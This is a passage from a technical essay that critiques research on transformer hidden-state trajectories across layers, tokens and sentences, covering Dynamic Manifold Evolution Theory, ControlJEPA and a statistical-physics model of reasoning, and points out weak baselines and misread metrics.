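Running an ordinary model's layers in a loop wouldn't settle the matter, because it creates a new system whose behaviour depends on how the researcher feeds the output back in. Blayney and colleagues point out that an earlier study of looped pretrained models included the final normalization in the loop, which kept the hidden states from growing. A fixed point found this way is a property of the looped system, not of the model's usual single pass.

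The warnings about measurement do apply, since they don't depend on shared weights. In any model, growing vectors can make states appear to converge when measured by cosine similarity, and the distance to the last recorded state always ends at zero because that state is compared with itself.

Some findings about the role of individual layers may also carry over between looped and ordinary models. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely attention spreads at each layer and compared one pass of a looped model with the full depth of an ordinary one. The correlation was 0.89 for retrofitted Llama and 0.81 for Parcae, but −0.24 for Huginn. Retrofitted Llama started from an ordinary model's weights, so it may have inherited the pattern. Parcae didn't start from such weights, so its result is better evidence that looped and ordinary models divide work between layers in similar ways. The comparison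 only covers what happens within one pass, so it doesn't show whether an ordinary model would converge with more layers.

For trajectories across tokens, the state must include the key-value cache, whether the model feeds back hidden states or tokens. But sensitivity measured with continuous thoughts does not apply to ordinary text.

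## Checking a paper that moves between the two trajectories

Many papers write h_t for a hidden state and let t count layers in one formula and tokens in another. Each formula may be reasonable by itself, which makes the switch easy to miss. Five questions help to find it:

1. Which index is time? It can count layers, tokens, sentences or passes through a loop.
2. What is the full state? Across layers, it is the whole row of hidden states at one layer. Across tokens, it is the key-value cache together with the newest token.
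3. Does one rule repeat? Across tokens, the weights stay the same. Across layers, they differ unless the model loops.
4. Which null model fits the measure?
5. Does the evidence lie on the same axis as the theory?

For the fourth question, researchers often use surrogate data, which are artificial sequences that keep some features of the original and randomize others (*A Zipf-preserving, long-range correlated surrogate for written language and other symbolic sequences*, 2026). *Semantic burstiness across principal directions of textual variation* (2026) shuffles the words of a text. This keeps the word counts, the covariance of the word vectors and their principal components, so any difference from the original must come from word order. A measure that ignores order gives the same result for both texts, so this control can't test it.

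In that study, shuffling the words only rearranges their vectors. In a transformer, shuffling the words and rerunning the model produces new hidden states, which is different from reordering the states already recorded. A paper that reports a "shuffled" baseline has to specify which method it used.

### Dynamic Manifold Evolution Theory

Zhang and Dong (2025), in *Dynamic Manifold Evolution Theory*, describe text generation as movement through a landscape:

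h_{t+1} = h_t + Δt × (−∇V(h_t) + g(h_t, u_t))

V is an energy that is supposed to be low where the text is coherent, and −∇V points downhill. The function g is a push from the context u_t, and Δt is the step size. If V has several valleys, a state should move into one and stay there. The theory calls these valleys attractors.

The paper's first version tested this on DeepSeek-R1, with 400 continuations of the single prompt "The future of AI is", each 100 tokens long. The revised version covers six models and 1,080 runs.

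Time in the equation means layers. A table in the first version pairs "evolution time" with the layer index, the energy with the feed-forward block and the push with attention. The revised version justifies the equation by the small size of residual updates. But the theory's three measures use only the last layer, and there time means tokens:

- C, "state continuity", is the average distance between the states at successive tokens.
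- Q is a silhouette score, which measures how well the states separate into clusters.
- P, "topological persistence", adds up how long loops last in the cloud of states as one connects points over larger and larger distances.

Small residual updates don't make successive tokens' states similar, because each column starts from its own token's embedding.

The equation's state is a single vector, so u_t would have to contain the hidden states at earlier positions if time means layers, and the whole cache if it means tokens.

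The equation also uses the same V and g at every step, although each layer has its own weights. If the energy differs between layers, a step that lowers one layer's energy may raise the next layer's, so the state need not approach any particular valley. The first version supports the energy term by proving that a wide enough feed-forward block can approximate any smooth downhill field, but this doesn't show that trained blocks do so. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* found that part of the average movement across layers rotates, which pure downhill motion can't do.

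A stability theorem in the first version has a similar gap. It assumes that the context never pushes a state away from equilibrium more strongly than the energy pulls it back. This is the same as assuming that the distance from equilibrium, suitably measured, never grows, and the experiments don't test this assumption.

In the revised version, Zhang and Dong call the correspondence between the equation and the parts of a transformer a functional analogy. This is fair, and more cautious than the "rigorous proof" in the first version. They also list cross-layer dynamical analysis as an open problem. One such analysis would estimate V from some texts and check whether V falls from layer to layer in other texts.

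### Silhouette scores ignore order

Let a(i) be the average distance from point i to the other points in its cluster, and b(i) the average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The silhouette score is the average over all points of

(b(i) − a(i)) / max(a(i), b(i))

Nothing in this formula depends on when the trajectory visited a point. Take the points 0, 1, 10 and 11, with 0 and 1 in one cluster and 10 and 11 in the other:

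| Order of visits | Changes of cluster | Average step | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 10, 11 | 1 | 3.7 | 0.90 |
| 0, 10, 1, 11 | 3 | 9.7 | 0.90 |

A trajectory that stays in each cluster for several steps gets the same score as one that changes cluster at every step, because neither the score nor the clustering algorithm uses the time order. Topological persistence depends only on the distances between points, so C is the only one of the three measures that can detect a change in order.

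The revised version reports a silhouette score of 0.517, higher than a permuted baseline at p < 0.001, but doesn't give the baseline's score or the permutation method. Zhang and Dong may have permuted the cluster labels, since reordering the states in time without changing the clusters would leave the score at 0.517. Random labels usually score near or below zero, so almost any sensible clustering would beat them.

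Data without clusters can still get a high silhouette score. Points spread evenly along a line score 0.63 when the two halves of the line are treated as clusters. A better baseline would run the same clustering algorithm on random points that have no clusters but have the same covariance as the hidden states. That would test whether the clusters are real, but showing that they are attractors would still require perturbing a state and checking whether it returns.

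The first version also uses two-dimensional plots to describe three phases in a generated text. The path explores for about 10 tokens, expands between tokens 30 and 60, and converges between tokens 70 and 100. But a path can appear to converge in such a plot when it doesn't. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) projected a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions onto its principal components, the directions in which it varies most. After t of n steps, the position along component k is approximately proportional to cos(πkt/n). This curve is flat at t = n, so the plotted walk slows down at the end, although the walk's actual steps don't shrink. A row of hidden states isn't a random walk, but slowing down in this kind of plot is weak evidence of convergence for either trajectory.

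### Findings that remain true across tokens

In the revised version, changing the decoding settings lowered perplexity from 48.5 to 14.6. This is a result about sampling and doesn't depend on the theory. The clusters are also a finding about final-layer states, if they still hold against a better baseline.

The link between step length and text quality is less clear. A large C means long steps, so "continuity" is a confusing name for it. The first version predicts lower perplexity when C is large, but its proof sketch relies on small steps. In its regression, C has a coefficient of −0.031 for log perplexity, so texts with longer steps had lower perplexity. The paper nevertheless concludes that smoother trajectories reduce perplexity.

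In the revised version, a shuffling control reduces the coefficient of C from −0.96 to −0.55. The paper describes −0.55 as near zero, but it is still significant at p < 0.001. If the control shuffled the states within each text, C became the average distance between randomly chosen states, which measures how spread out they are. More than half of the association would then come from spread rather than order. C has the opposite sign in the main regression, and adding Q and P explains almost no further variance.

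Even a reliable correlation between step length and perplexity wouldn't show that one causes the other. Temperature affects the hidden states only through the words, so step length and perplexity are two properties of the same text.

Stated exactly, the main claim would be that in 1,080 runs of six models, the final-layer states at generated tokens formed clusters with a silhouette score of 0.517, and that perplexity depended on the decoding settings.

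### ControlJEPA

Nguyen, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *ControlJEPA*, present a fine-tuning method that keeps token trajectories close to a straight line. For each segment of text, they draw a line from the first final-layer state to the last and measure how far the states in between are from it. V_t is the squared distance at token t divided by the squared length of the line between the two end states. Training adds a penalty when

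V_{t+1} > γV_t + τ

where γ is below one and τ allows some deviation. If V starts at zero and never violates this limit, it stays below τ/(1 − γ), so the trajectory remains inside a tube.

Time means tokens in both the theory and the measurements, so the paper passes the first and fifth questions. The problem is the state. The paper writes

h_{t+1} = F(h_t, x_{t+1})

where x_{t+1} is the new token, but also defines h_t as a function of the whole text so far. The copying example shows that the last top vector and the new token can be too little to determine the next one, and injectivity rescues the equation only by letting F reconstruct the text.

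Nguyen and colleagues later give a more general rule, whose input includes the preceding hidden states and anything else that affects the update. If the input includes enough, such a rule can describe any sequence. But the theory they borrow, input-to-state stability, normally assumes that the input comes from outside the system, while here it includes the system's own past. Writing the update as h[L,t+1] = G(X_t, w_{t+1}), with the cache X_t as the state and w_{t+1} as the new token, would avoid this problem.

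The measure also needs a null model, because the line passes through the segment's own end state, which makes V zero at both ends of every segment, even for a random path. If the steps are independent, V rises to about 0.25 halfway and then falls back to zero. If the states themselves are independent, the first state, the last state and any state in between form an equilateral triangle. V is then about 0.75 at every token between the ends, so a flat profile alone does not show stability.

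The theorem for imperfect training doesn't rule out such paths either. It limits the average of V to

(τ + training penalty) / (1 − γ)

Nguyen and colleagues report a penalty of about 0.69, and γ = 0.95 worked best in one of their ablations. With these values, the limit is at least 13.8, far above the 0.75 for independent points. Any benefit in practice therefore has to come from how training changes the model, not from this guarantee.

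In the experiments, training with the penalty did raise accuracy by about 10 percentage points over ordinary fine-tuning on both GSM8K and NQ-Open, a set of factual questions. When the model generated text with the penalty switched off, its states also stayed closer to the line, and their distance from it varied less.

The appendix goes further and attributes this to "a global attractor" that corrects deviations at every step. No experiment perturbed a state to see whether it returned. The perturbation would have to be made below the final layer, because later columns don't read the final-layer state directly. During generation, the segment's last state doesn't exist yet, so the model can't compute how far the current state is from the line.

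An exact version of the claim would be "After training with this penalty, the final-layer states of generated text stayed closer to the line between a segment's first and last states than after ordinary fine-tuning."

### Sentences as time steps

Carson and Reisizadeh (2025), in *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, take the final-layer state at the end of each sentence and model its movement with a stochastic differential equation:

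dh = μ(h, Z) dt + B(h, Z) dW

The drift μ is the predictable part of the movement, W is random noise, and B sets the size of that noise. Z is a hidden regime that can switch during an answer and change both μ and B. The fitted version of the model is discrete and takes one step per sentence.

Here, too, the theory and the evidence both follow the generated text. The same fitted rule applies at every sentence until the regime changes. But one vector per sentence doesn't capture the full state, and the drift uses only 40 directions, which contain about half of the variance. The noise term therefore has to cover the missing directions and the cache, as well as any randomness in sampling.

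The data comprise about 9,800 trajectories from eight models, with 40,000 sentence-to-sentence steps. A single linear rule explained 51% of the variance in the next state, and a model with four regimes explained 68% on held-out trajectories. The 68% figure may be too high. Carson and Reisizadeh define the regime probabilities from the states up to the current sentence, but compute them with the forward-backward algorithm, which normally also uses later states. If they used its full output, the predictions were based partly on the states being predicted.

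They found the regimes by grouping the errors of the linear rule, and they take the groups as a sign of "metastable semantic basins", regions where a state stays for a long time before leaving. They compare the state to a particle in a landscape with two valleys, whose positions form two groups. But errors in predicted steps aren't positions. If someone repeatedly tosses a coin to decide whether to step left or right, the errors around the average step form two groups, yet the walker has no tendency to stay anywhere.

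The data are also poorly suited to finding basins. Carson and Reisizadeh removed small steps to reduce jitter, but a state that has settled would be expected to take small steps. The remaining trajectories average only about four steps each. If the linear fit pooled several models or benchmarks, the groups of errors could also reflect differences between them.

A linear rule can predict well even when there are no dynamics. Suppose each answer has its own topic and its sentences vary independently around it. If differences between answers account for 71% of the variance, the current sentence explains about 0.71² = 50% of the variance in the next. Shuffling the sentences within each answer would not change this figure, so a shuffle would be a suitable control, but Carson and Reisizadeh don't report one.

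*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) ran this control on a similar switching model. The model predicted the next state better than a single linear rule when the sentences were in their real order. It did worse in every setting after they were shuffled, so the advantage depended on order. The same result on Carson and Reisizadeh's data would be evidence for their regimes, but not for basins.

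The paper's strongest case for basins is an experiment on about 3,000 longer trajectories of around 50 sentences each. The experiment inserted misinformation at chosen steps and repeatedly measured how likely the language model was to call the false claim true. The scores tended to stay near 0 or move sharply towards 1, and a model with three regimes predicted which side the score would end on in 88% of cases for Llama 2 70B and 85% for Gemma 7B. The misinformation remains in the cache, where the language model can attend to it at every later token, so a score that stays near 1 may not mean that a basin is holding the state. Removing the misinformation from the text and recomputing the cache would show whether the score stays high without it.

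An exact sentence for the main experiment would be "A linear model that switches between four regimes predicts the final-layer state from one sentence to the next better than a single linear model does."
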